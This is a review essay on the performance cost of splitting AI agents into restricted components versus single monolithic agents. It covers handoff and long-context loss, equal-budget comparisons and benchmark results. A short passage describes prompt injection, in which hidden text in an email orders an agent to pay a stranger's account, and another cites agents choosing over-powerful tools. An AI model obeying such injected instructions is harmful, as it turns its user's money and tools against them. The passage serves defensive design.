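# The performance cost of modular agent architectures compared with monolithic models

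## What is being compared, and what counts as a cost?

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools as well as producing text. It might search the web, edit a file or send a payment, and it uses each result to choose the next step. Developers can build an agent as a monolith, in which one model does the whole task, or as a modular system, in which several components each do part of the task and pass results to one another. Often each component can access only some of the information and tools.

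Many proposals for safer AI rely on modular architectures, because a small component with few powers is easier to check and can do less damage. But components use computation to coordinate, an error in one can spread to the next, and details get lost between them. The greater these drawbacks are, the more reason developers have to build a monolithic model despite the added safety of a modular one. Estimating the drawbacks requires careful definitions, since researchers use the word "agent" for quite different systems and measure the drawbacks in different units.

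### One assistant in four builds

For example, an assistant might read a small firm's email and pay the invoices it finds there. The inbox holds a newsletter and a printing company's invoice for £600. An older thread shows that the company agreed to a discount, so the correct amount is £480.

The first build is a single agent, one model instance that plans and acts in one loop and keeps the whole history. It opens the invoice, searches for earlier mail from the printer, finds the discount and calls the payment tool. After each step, the software adds the action and its result to a running record and gives the model that record again before the next step. The text the model can draw on at each step is its context. Developers measure context, and model providers bill for it, in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues,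 2025) defines a single-agent system by its one "reasoning locus", meaning that one model instance does all the perception, planning and action in one sequential loop. An agent that uses tools or reviews its own draft still counts as a single agent. Past a certain length, the software has to cut the record. Long-context loss is the drop in a single agent's success as its context fills up.

A compound system is any system that combines several model calls, tools or pieces of ordinary code. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the term to a post by the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. The survey excludes further training of a model on its own, because that refines the model without combining it with anything. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) adds that explicit control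 logic determines which component handles an input, what context it gets and how the results fit together. As a compound system, the email assistant could be a script that fetches new mail every hour and processes it in a fixed order that no model can change. One model call labels each message as an invoice or something else, a second extracts the payee and the amount, and ordinary code checks the payee against a supplier list and sends the money.

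Taken literally, this definition also covers a single agent with a search tool, so the label alone does not determine whether a system counts as modular or monolithic. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), another survey, notes that authors often use "compound AI system" and "multi-agent system" interchangeably. The important distinction for cost is whether one model instance keeps the whole history.

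In a multi-agent system, two or more model instances share the task and communicate through messages or shared files. For example, one agent might sort the mail, a second check invoices and a third make payments. A handoff is the point where one component passes work to another. If the message to the paying agent omits the discount and reads only "pay the printer £600", that agent has no thread to consult and pays too much. Handoff loss is the drop in task success that occurs because the receiving component has a message instead of the full history. Kim and colleagues consider some handoff loss unavoidable because agents must compress the global context into messages, and they speak of a "coordination tax".

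The last build adds restricted components, which the designer deliberately denies some information, tools or permissions. The component that reads mail has no payment tool, and the one that pays never receives raw email and can transfer money only to approved accounts. This design is a response to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user. If the newsletter contains invisible text ordering a transfer to a stranger's account, a single agent with every tool might obey. The restricted reader cannot pay anyone. It could still write a false invoice into its message to the paying component, in which case the list of approved accounts would have to stop the transfer.

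### Four ways to connect agents

A team of agents also needs a rule for which agents communicate with each other. Kim and colleagues describe four patterns of communication. A bigger job illustrates them better than a single invoice, so suppose the firm has sixty overdue bills and wants to know which to pay this week.

In the independent-workers design, three agents work on the problem separately and send their answers to a collector. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the collector only joins the texts, without comparing them or counting votes. The agents never exchange messages, so they cannot correct each other.

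A centralized team has an orchestrator, the component that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It gives each worker twenty bills, reads the answers, and can overrule an answer or ask the worker to check it again. The workers talk only to the orchestrator.

Peer agents have no coordinator. Each agent sends its findings to all the others, and they debate in rounds until they agree. The hybrid pattern keeps the orchestrator but also lets workers message each other, which would help if two of them had bills from the same supplier.

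The patterns differ in how many model calls they require. If one agent needs up to k calls, n independent agents need up to about n × k, and an orchestrator that runs r rounds with n workers generates up to about r × n × k, plus its own calls. With ten calls per agent, three agents and two rounds, a single agent makes ten calls, independent workers make about thirty, and an orchestrator's workers or peers that debate for two rounds make about sixty. The hybrid adds calls for direct exchanges between agents. To keep the total budget fixed, experimenters usually allow each agent fewer steps.

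The choice of pattern also affects how far hostile text can spread. When all agents exchange messages as peers, a malicious instruction hidden in one email can reach every agent directly. With an orchestrator, it must first pass through one component, which can be either a useful checkpoint or a single point of failure.

### Why safety researchers want restricted parts

Least privilege is a fifty-year-old rule in computer security that every program should run with only the permissions its job requires. This limits the harm from an accident or a break-in and leaves reviewers fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners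 also advise organizations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

*PRISM* (2026) describes mainstream agent software as granting authorization once per session and listing every connected tool for the model at the start. The system then has no permission decisions to make while it runs, but an email assistant that can make payments keeps that power even when the inbox contains only newsletters. Agents also sometimes use more power than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

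A designer can restrict an agent at several depths. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five: which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the tool at all, what arguments a call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority an agent may give to a helper. For the email assistant, these could mean hiding the payment tool from the reader, blocking payment until there is an invoice, capping the amount, blanking out account numbers in search results, and forbidding the payer to pass on its bank access. The performance cost depends on the depth. A cap on payments does not affect most of the morning's work, but hiding the mailbox from the payer changes what it can know about every invoice.

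The most ambitious version of the idea replaces the general agent altogether. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". For example, a translation service can draw on enormous knowledge of the world while doing nothing except translating text. Part of the safety argument is that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, so designers can limit a system by controlling what information passes between its parts, even when the neural networks inside remain opaque. Developers can also test a narrow component by itself, in several settings, and have independently built components check one another's proposals. Drexler grants that this mitigates but does not solve the problem of controlling general agents, since the same services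 would make such agents easier to build. He also claims that general agents "offer no compelling value" over a full set of services, which is still disputed.

### The safety tax

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for the cost, in money or otherwise, of making sure that a system is safe. The main cost is usually lost performance. They argue that the higher the tax, the stronger the temptation to skip the measure and proceed unsafely. They give the example of a rule to build only AI at the level of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the rule would not work because newer systems are so useful that many developers would build them anyway. Dung and Mai therefore count unwillingness or inability to pay the tax as one way a safety technique can fail, alongside deceptive models and collusion between systems.

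Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as a high-tax technique. In it, a human supervisor breaks a hard problem into easier pieces for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. Having a person divide every task is expensive, and some tasks may be too complex for a person to divide. Of the seven techniques compared, the established, low-tax ones have nearly all the same weaknesses, while the two high-tax ones, including iterated amplification, avoid many of them. Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, but if it is roughly right, the techniques that would add most to existing protection are also the ones developers have most reason to leave out.

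For agent architectures, the tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up compared with the best unrestricted alternative. "Best" matters because an unrestricted team may beat a single agent on some tasks. Comparing a restricted team with a single agent on those tasks would understate the tax.

### Units of cost

Success rate is the most common measure. Security researchers usually call it utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes when no attack is present. A difference in success rate can be reported in several ways. On a benchmark of real software bugs, Kim and colleagues measured an average success rate of 52.2% for single agents and 50.6% for centralized teams. That is a fall of 1.6 percentage points, a relative fall of 3.1%, or an error rate 1.03 times as high (49.4% against 47.8%). All three are correct, but a reader who mistakes the relative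 fall for percentage points would think the difference was about twice as large as it was.

Token use translates fairly directly into money, but latency does not always rise with it. Workers that run in parallel can finish sooner while using more tokens, though an orchestrator that waits for its slowest worker adds time. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* accordingly treats accuracy, latency and cost as separate dimensions, and the arrangement of components as a choice of trade-off among them.

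Another cost of restrictions is that the system refuses or cannot do some legitimate tasks. A payment filter may block a real invoice by mistake, which engineers call a false denial. A design that pays only approved accounts cannot pay a new supplier without a person's help, however accurate the filter is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations of least privilege should report false denials, delay and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

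Engineering work is the hardest to quantify. Somebody has to write the control logic and keep the permission lists up to date. Improving the system is also harder. Developers can train a single neural network end to end by passing error signals back through all its layers. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* explains that those signals do not pass through a search engine or ordinary code, so compound systems need other methods.

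### How unequal computation misleads

In many published comparisons, the two systems had different prompts, tools or amounts of computation. Kim and colleagues see this as a main obstacle to telling what the architecture itself contributes. In their experiments, teams of agents used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent at matched performance, depending on how the agents were connected.

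An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the question is whether an invoice is genuine, yes or no. A single agent answers correctly 70% of the time and uses 2,000 tokens. A team of agents discusses the invoice, uses 10,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time. The team seems to be ten points better. But the firm could have spent the same 10,000 tokens on five separate attempts by the single agent and taken the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If the attempts err independently, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

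0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84.

| System | Tokens per invoice | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one attempt | 2,000 | 70% |
| Team of agents | 10,000 | 80% |
| Single agent, five attempts and a vote | 10,000 | 84% |

When both systems are allowed the same amount of computation, the team scores four points lower. The first comparison had combined a fourteen-point gain from the extra tokens with a four-point loss from the teamwork.

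The example favors the single agent in one respect, because attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so voting helps less than the formula predicts. Voting also suits questions better than actions, since some actions, such as paying an invoice, should not be repeated. For longer tasks, an experimenter can instead let the single agent take more steps, as Kim and colleagues did when they matched the total number of steps on both sides. "Equal budget" can therefore mean several things, and experiments are needed to show whether one agent generally beats a team under it.

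### Dividing the work and restricting the parts

Even at equal budget, dividing work among agents and restricting their permissions each carry a performance cost. The two are easy to confuse because safety designs usually do both. A firm could divide work alone by giving three agents full access to its mailbox and bank account, or restrict permissions alone by capping the payments a single agent can make. A fair test changes one thing at a time. The performance gap between a single agent with full access and a team with full access is the cost of division, and the gap between that team and the same team with fewer permissions is the cost of restriction. Comparing the unrestricted single agent with the restricted team gives only the sum of the two.

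*PRISM* offers a way to measure the second part. It defines how necessary a tool is as the change in the probability of success when an experimenter switches the tool off. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical (16 tools have 65,536 subsets), so the method tests a sample and trains a model to estimate the rest.

The two costs can also interact. When the reader isn't allowed to pay, it has to write a message to a component that is, so the restriction creates a handoff. A poor message does limited harm as long as the payer can open the original thread and find the discount. If the payer can't open the thread, the same message costs the firm £120.

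## In theory, must splitting a task lose performance?

The paying agent that never learns of the discount illustrates a general mathematical result. A message contains only what its writer took from the context, so an agent that reads only the message cannot know more about the right answer than an agent that has read everything. This result favors a single agent, but other researchers have proved that a team's advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer. Both results are sound, but they rest on different assumptions about how well an agent uses its context and how much computation it is allowed.

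### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the case for the single agent with information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The agents compute M from C, perhaps with some randomness in the wording, and have no other access to Y. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By a standard theorem called the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information about its source, so

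I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Less information matters only if it leads to more mistakes, and a second step covers this. Take the best possible rule for turning the team's messages into an answer. A single agent with the full context could imitate the team by writing the same messages to itself, ignoring everything else and applying the same rule. It would then be right exactly as often as the team. Since imitation is one of the strategies open to the single agent, its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the team's. (Imitation also takes as much computation as the team used, so the comparison makes sense only at equal budget.)

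The inequality allows a split system to perform as well as a single agent. Suppose half of the printer's invoices qualify for a discount that appears only in an older thread. If the message reads "invoice from the printer, £600", the payer has to guess whether £600 is right and will be wrong half the time. If the reader adds "discount agreed, pay £480" whenever the discount applies, the payer does as well as an agent with the whole mailbox, because nothing else in the thread affects the payment.

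The argument also depends on what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", meaning that the single agent uses all the information in its context. A language model may miss some of it, which they represent by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃. The theorem still guarantees that I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), but not that I(Y; C̃) ≥ I(Y; M). Agents that each read a short passage closely could write messages with more useful information than one overloaded agent gets from the whole context. Tran and Kiela therefore expected teams to catch up in degraded contexts, and a team did outperform the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones.

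### The size of the loss

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, reach a similar conclusion through decision theory. They treat a multi-agent system as a network of stages without loops. All stages may share some evidence, such as the user's request, and each may also have its own, such as the output of a tool. No such network can beat a central decision maker that sees all the same evidence and always picks the action with the lowest expected loss. When every stage works from the same documents, as a planner, a worker and a critic often do, the network's designer is only choosing how to compress those documents for the stage that decides.

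Their most useful result gives the exact size of the loss. Suppose the final stage reports a probability for each possible answer, and the scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. The average loss from communication is then the average distance between the probabilities given the full history H and those given the message M alone. The scoring rule determines how that distance is measured. With the logarithmic score, the average loss is I(Y; H | M), the information about the answer Y that is in the history but missing from the message. In the invoice example, the mailbox determines the amount, but the short message leaves two equally likely amounts, so the loss is one bit per invoice. If the message passes through several agents in a row, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each handoff.

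The number of agents therefore doesn't reliably predict how much performance a design loses. A chain of two agents can lose everything, while a chain of ten loses nothing if it preserves the relevant probabilities. An extra stage can improve the best achievable decision only if it adds new evidence, for example by running a test or looking up a supplier. A critic that rereads the same text adds none. For the same reason, Ao and colleagues warn that a comparison in which the team has an additional search tool measures the value of the information as well as the effect of the architecture.

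They also ran a test with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. Relays of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, and guessing would have scored 25%. But only the first agent in each relay saw the question, and in the three-agent version it was told to analyze the question without answering it. Few designers would hide the task from the agent that has to finish it, so these scores show how bad a handoff can get rather than how much a typical one loses. The message format also made a large difference. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay scored 75.2% when it passed on four probabilities and 58.1% when it passed on prose. Part of that gain presumably came from letting the first agent indicate its answer.

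The theory assumes an ideal central decision maker, but a real model with all the evidence can fall well short of that ideal. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) studies joint decisions in which each agent sees only part of the situation. When one agent received everyone's observations, perfectly merged, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did unexpectedly badly. Both did significantly better when agents discussed the same merged observations before deciding. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the information was identical in both conditions, the models must have used it better after discussion. But discussion also takes more computation, and a single agent allowed to reason for longer might have improved as much.

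### Gains that grow with depth

*On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to favor teams. It describes a task by its depth d, the number of sequential reasoning steps, and its width w, the number of different skills each step requires. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability q, it completes a step with probability s = qʷ and the whole task with probability sᵈ.

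In the team, N agents attempt each step, and an aggregator picks the correct result with probability r whenever at least one agent has found it. The team's chance of success is

[r × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)]ᵈ.

This is the version that their proofs use. The printed definition applies r only once, for the whole task.

Suppose a single agent completes each step of a task 90% of the time, and a team of three such agents has a perfect aggregator. All three agents fail at the same step only once in a thousand times, so the team completes each step with probability 0.999. On a ten-step task, the single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 99%. On a fifty-step task, the single agent succeeds 0.5% of the time and the team 95%. The team is therefore about 2.8 times as likely to succeed at ten steps and about 185 times as likely at fifty. This ratio keeps growing with depth, but it levels off at (rN)ᵈ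 as width increases.

Much of this advantage comes from the assumption that agents fail independently, which copies of the same model tend not to do. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), the gains from voting among copies level off as their number grows. The aggregator must also be very accurate. In the example, a team does worse than one agent if its aggregator picks the correct result less than 90.1% of the time. The theorem applies only when the team is already ahead. The formula also allows the team to combine one agent's first step with another agent's second. If the aggregator could only choose among three finished answers, the team would be at most three times as likely to succeed as a single agent, and at fifty steps it would succeed about 1.5% of the time.

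The theorem also doesn't count the extra attempts against the team. On a fifty-step task, a single agent makes fifty calls and the team makes 150, plus the aggregator's. Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that the agents in the theorem don't divide the task. Every agent works on every step, and none has to continue from another's summary. The single agent is also as reliable at step fifty as at step one, so it has no long-context loss for a team to avoid. They read the theorem as a result about the value of repeated attempts, which seems right. One agent that tried each step three times, with an equally good checker, would have the same chance of success.

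Tang and colleagues compared one Qwen-2.5-32B model with debating teams of four to six agents on 900 math problems and 2,500 writing tasks. The teams' advantage grew with depth and, more weakly, with width, as the theory predicts. But the teams had a larger compute budget, so these results also don't show whether the advantage came from teamwork or extra computation.

### What a full context does to a model

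If the information argument requires a model to use its context perfectly, it matters how far real models fall short of that. Models can perform worse when the context is long, even if it still contains the full record, including the relevant sentence.

Anchan and Sen review the evidence that models perform worse as their context grows. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues tested thirteen models and found that eleven scored less than half their short-context result at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Du and colleagues found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) that accuracy drops with length even when the model has located the right passage. Sinha and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that errors already in an agent's context also make further errors more likely.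 All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is now.

The size of the long-context loss also depends on what counts as a failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, 100 arithmetic problems behind varying amounts of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% as the context grew from about 100 tokens to 63,000. The prompt began with an instruction to give the answer in a set format on the last line. The model always included that line in the shortest context but omitted it from 25.5% of responses in the longest, though the right number was usually elsewhere in the text. A program that needed the line would have failed on a quarter of the longest-context responses, even though a person reading them would have seen no long-context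 loss. If models also follow safety rules at the top of a long context less reliably, a single agent with a long history has a safety problem as well as a performance problem, but the pilot tested only a formatting rule.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) is a theoretical study of how splitting affects the handling of long inputs in systems of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A team can finish in fewer sequential steps than one agent only by communicating more. If the communication a task needs stays constant as the input grows, a single agent can also solve it in a constant number of steps. For some tasks, splitting lets a system process larger contexts without added overhead, while for others it does so only with a lot of communication and saves no steps.

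### The crossover depth

Anchan and Sen combine long-context loss and handoff loss, which they call the "attention tax" and the "handoff tax", in one formula. Their task is a chain of L steps, all of which must succeed. A step's chance of failure rises with the amount of text in the context. They measure each step's loss as the negative logarithm of its chance of success, so that they can add losses instead of multiplying probabilities. A small loss nearly equals the chance of failure, so a loss of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of failure.

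The single agent's context grows by k tokens at every step, and each additional token raises the loss by λ. In the split version, a fresh agent takes over after every step. It starts from the task description and a summary of s tokens, so its context stays short, but each handoff adds a loss of h. At step t the single agent therefore loses λ × (k(t − 1) − s) more than a fresh agent would. Adding this up over all steps after the first and subtracting the L − 1 handoffs gives the net advantage of splitting:

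(L − 1) × (½λkL − λs − h).

This is positive when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

The first whole number of steps above that limit is the crossover depth. It can't be less than two, since a one-step task has no handoff. The top of the fraction is the performance lost in a handoff, including the loss from the extra text the next agent has to read. The bottom is the loss that each step adds to all later ones. The crossover depth therefore rises with the loss per handoff and falls as long-context loss gets steeper.

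Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The slope λ is 0.000005 per token and the handoff loss h is 0.02. They chose these values because they seemed plausible and did not measure them. With these values, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while a single agent fails 5% of the time at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. The limit is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so splitting performs better from 22 transactions on.

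That crossover applies to a team that hands over after every transaction, which is more often than it should. Longer chunks mean fewer handoffs but fuller contexts. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about

√(2h / (λk)) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5,

so each agent should handle four or five transactions. The same equations give these chances of reconciling the whole ledger correctly:

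| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

When each agent handles five transactions, splitting starts to outperform a single agent at eight transactions instead of 22. Where to divide a task can therefore matter more than whether to use one agent or several.

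If λ is zero, so that a full context does no harm, the single agent does at least as well as the split system at every task length. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion, as do Ao and colleagues, and both groups assume an agent that uses any amount of context perfectly. If the loss rises with context and then levels off, splitting does better on long enough tasks only when a fresh agent avoids more total loss over its chunk than one handoff causes. A chunk of several steps can meet this condition even when a single step can't.

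The handoff loss depends on how much later steps need from earlier ones. It can be close to zero when each message contains the complete state of the task, as in a million-step run of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, cited by Anchan and Sen, where each message gave the position of every disk. Dependence between subtasks also seems to matter when developers train agents. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) distinguishes independent subtasks, such as two unrelated math problems, from dependent ones, such as when one agent reasons and another writes the final answer. According to Anchan and Sen's summary, training several agents takes less data when the subtasks are independent, while dependent subtasks bring a penalty that grows with the square of the number of agents.

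None of these advantages requires a second agent. Software can have a single agent write a summary, clear its context and continue from the summary. The formula treats this as splitting, with the same handoff loss and the same benefit from a shorter context. The theory therefore supports using fresh contexts on long tasks, but it gives no separate reason to assign agents different roles or permissions.

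The difference matters for safety designs because a security boundary has to go where permissions change, which may be far from the best place to start a fresh context. Paying one invoice might take six steps, with a handoff from reader to payer after the third. With the ledger's illustrative values, a single agent would succeed 91.9% of the time and the pair 91.3%, a drop of less than a point. But if the payer can't open the mailbox and one handoff message in ten lacks something the payer needs, the pair's success rate falls to 83.9%. The task is too short for the benefit of shorter contexts to make up the difference.

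### A test on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested the theory with gpt-oss-20b at a low reasoning setting. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and temporary holds. Other transactions released a hold or reversed an earlier payment. These included only the ID number of the original entry, which was three to twelve steps back, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. Padding brought each transaction to about 400 tokens.

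The single agent processed the whole ledger in one conversation. In the split system, a new agent took over after every five transactions and received a note listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems ran the same 100 ledgers at each of three depths, with a limit of 512 tokens per step.

| Transactions | Final balance correct, single agent | Final balance correct, split system |
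|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent failed at 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens and at 71% when it was above 36,000. Some of those failures happened because the model wrote longer reasoning in fuller contexts and hit the token limit. When Anchan and Sen excluded every ledger on which either system had hit the limit, the split system still did better at all three depths, though only 12 pairs of ledgers remained at depth 100.

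To predict these results, Anchan and Sen measured the effect of context on the single agent and the handoff loss on a separate set of ledgers. From these measurements they calculated a crossover at ten transactions. They treated fees separately because an agent that inherits a wrong balance will also get every later percentage wrong. Without the fee steps, they predicted success rates of 61%, 27% and 7% for the split system and observed 69%, 24% and 11%. The predictions used no data from the split system's runs. But Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis only after all the runs had finished, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

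At 100 transactions, the single agent read 2.0 million prompt tokens per ledger and the split system read 0.2 million, because the single agent rereads its whole record at every step. The two systems wrote almost the same amount of text at that length. At 20 transactions, the split system wrote about twice as much, 1,611 tokens against 806, and nearly all of the difference went into handoff notes. The advantage on short ledgers was therefore not measured with strictly equal numbers of written tokens.

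The task was unusually well suited to splitting. No transaction referred to anything more than twelve steps back, and each agent had instructions to write down the last twelve transactions. The note's designer therefore knew exactly what the next agent would need, whereas nobody can be sure which early detail will matter later in a research project or a large software change. The measured handoff loss in this task was accordingly small, at 0.036 per handoff (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18). The interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that these handoffs did any harm.

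The evidence for the crossover comes from one small model, tested mainly on one task. A model that handles long contexts better should have a later crossover, and Anchan and Sen expect the range in which a single agent performs better to widen as models improve. Their estimate of ten transactions is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. Since the shortest ledger had 20 transactions, no run tested whether a single agent outperforms on tasks below the estimated crossover.

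## With the same budget, does one agent beat a team?

On most tasks that researchers have tested, a single agent does at least as well as a team with the same budget. The exceptions can be large. On one financial research benchmark, a team solved about 80% more tasks. But experimenters rarely give both sides exactly the same computation, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which side had more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes a rule for this in *PACE*, a method for auditing such comparisons. If agents that never communicate do as well as the team with the same computation or less, teamwork brought no gain. To show a gain, the team has to beat such agents when they have at least as much computation.

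### Six kinds of work

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and the four team patterns described earlier on six benchmarks. They first posted the study in December 2025 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks, and eight on the other two because Anthropic had retired one. In total, they tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. All of them used the same prompts and tools, and the teams normally had three workers.

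Finance Agent contains research questions that a junior analyst might handle, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread across many web pages. In PlanCraft, the agent crafts objects in the game Minecraft. WorkBench covers office tasks such as managing email and calendars, SWE-bench Verified covers real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench covers command-line tasks. The table shows average success across models, ordered by the single agent's performance. Values marked "about" are calculated from rounded percentages.

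| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent workers | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |

Kim and colleagues report relative changes in performance ranging from +80.8%, where the orchestrated team gained 28 percentage points on Finance Agent, to −70.0%, where the independent workers lost 40 points on PlanCraft. Peers that debated did slightly better than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%) and WorkBench (66.4%). The relative change averaged −0.3% over all benchmarks and team patterns, but this average doesn't predict the result on any particular task.

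The records of individual runs suggest why the results for finance and crafting differed so much. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six diorite blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In the team, the orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the messages between agents used up computation. In financial research, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The single agent went through its sources in turn and didn't search widely enough.

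Independent workers also did well on Finance Agent, even though they never exchange messages. They account for about 20 points of the orchestrated team's 28-point gain, so most of the gain may come from searching in several places at once rather than from coordination.

It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report that they matched maximum steps and average reasoning tokens, at 4,800 tokens per trial. But their settings allow a single agent ten steps, while an orchestrator's three workers can take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in total. On their measure of successes per 1,000 tokens, single agents scored 67.7 and orchestrated teams 21.5. Since the two had nearly the same overall success rate, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

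If so, PlanCraft is strong evidence for the single agent, which won with less computation. Finance Agent is weaker evidence for teams, because a single agent with three times as many steps might have narrowed the gap.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results to predict when more agents help. In their equation, the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent's own success rises. It is roughly proportional to

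0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, coordination is likely to cost more than the team can gain.

This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but it has clear exceptions. On WorkBench, teams of peers beat a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. A low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee a gain either. Single agents left plenty of room to improve on Terminal-Bench, yet the orchestrated teams did worse.

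The statistical support for the threshold is mixed. There were only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark are not independent. Adjusting for this raises the p-value of the term that makes the benefit shrink from 0.004 to 0.105, which is no longer significant. Kim and colleagues still call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but they cite a different coefficient for it. That coefficient remains significant after the adjustment, but shows only that systems in general score higher on tasks where single agents score higher.

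Chance can also produce an apparent threshold. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each combination had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way. If a single agent scores above the threshold by chance, the team will look worse even if the two are equally good.

The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in success among results left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The equation is better at ranking architectures. It predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations left out, against 20% for random choice. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all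 three and was wrong each time. The evidence supports the threshold only as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", as Kim and colleagues describe it in the journal version.

Kim and colleagues also report a penalty for teams on tasks with many tools because, they argue, each agent has too little of the shared budget left to use the tools well. The evidence is weak. The p-value of the relevant term rises from 0.002 to 0.205 after the same adjustment, and the term's sign is puzzling. The term multiplies the number of tools by a measure of efficiency that is highest for single agents, and its coefficient is negative, so taken by itself it lowers the predicted success of single agents most when there are many tools. WorkBench has the most tools of the six benchmarks, 16, yet peer teams beat the single agent on it, and Kim and colleagues recommend peer teams for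 tasks like it. The other benchmarks have between two and seven tools and differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of tool count.

### Overhead and error amplification

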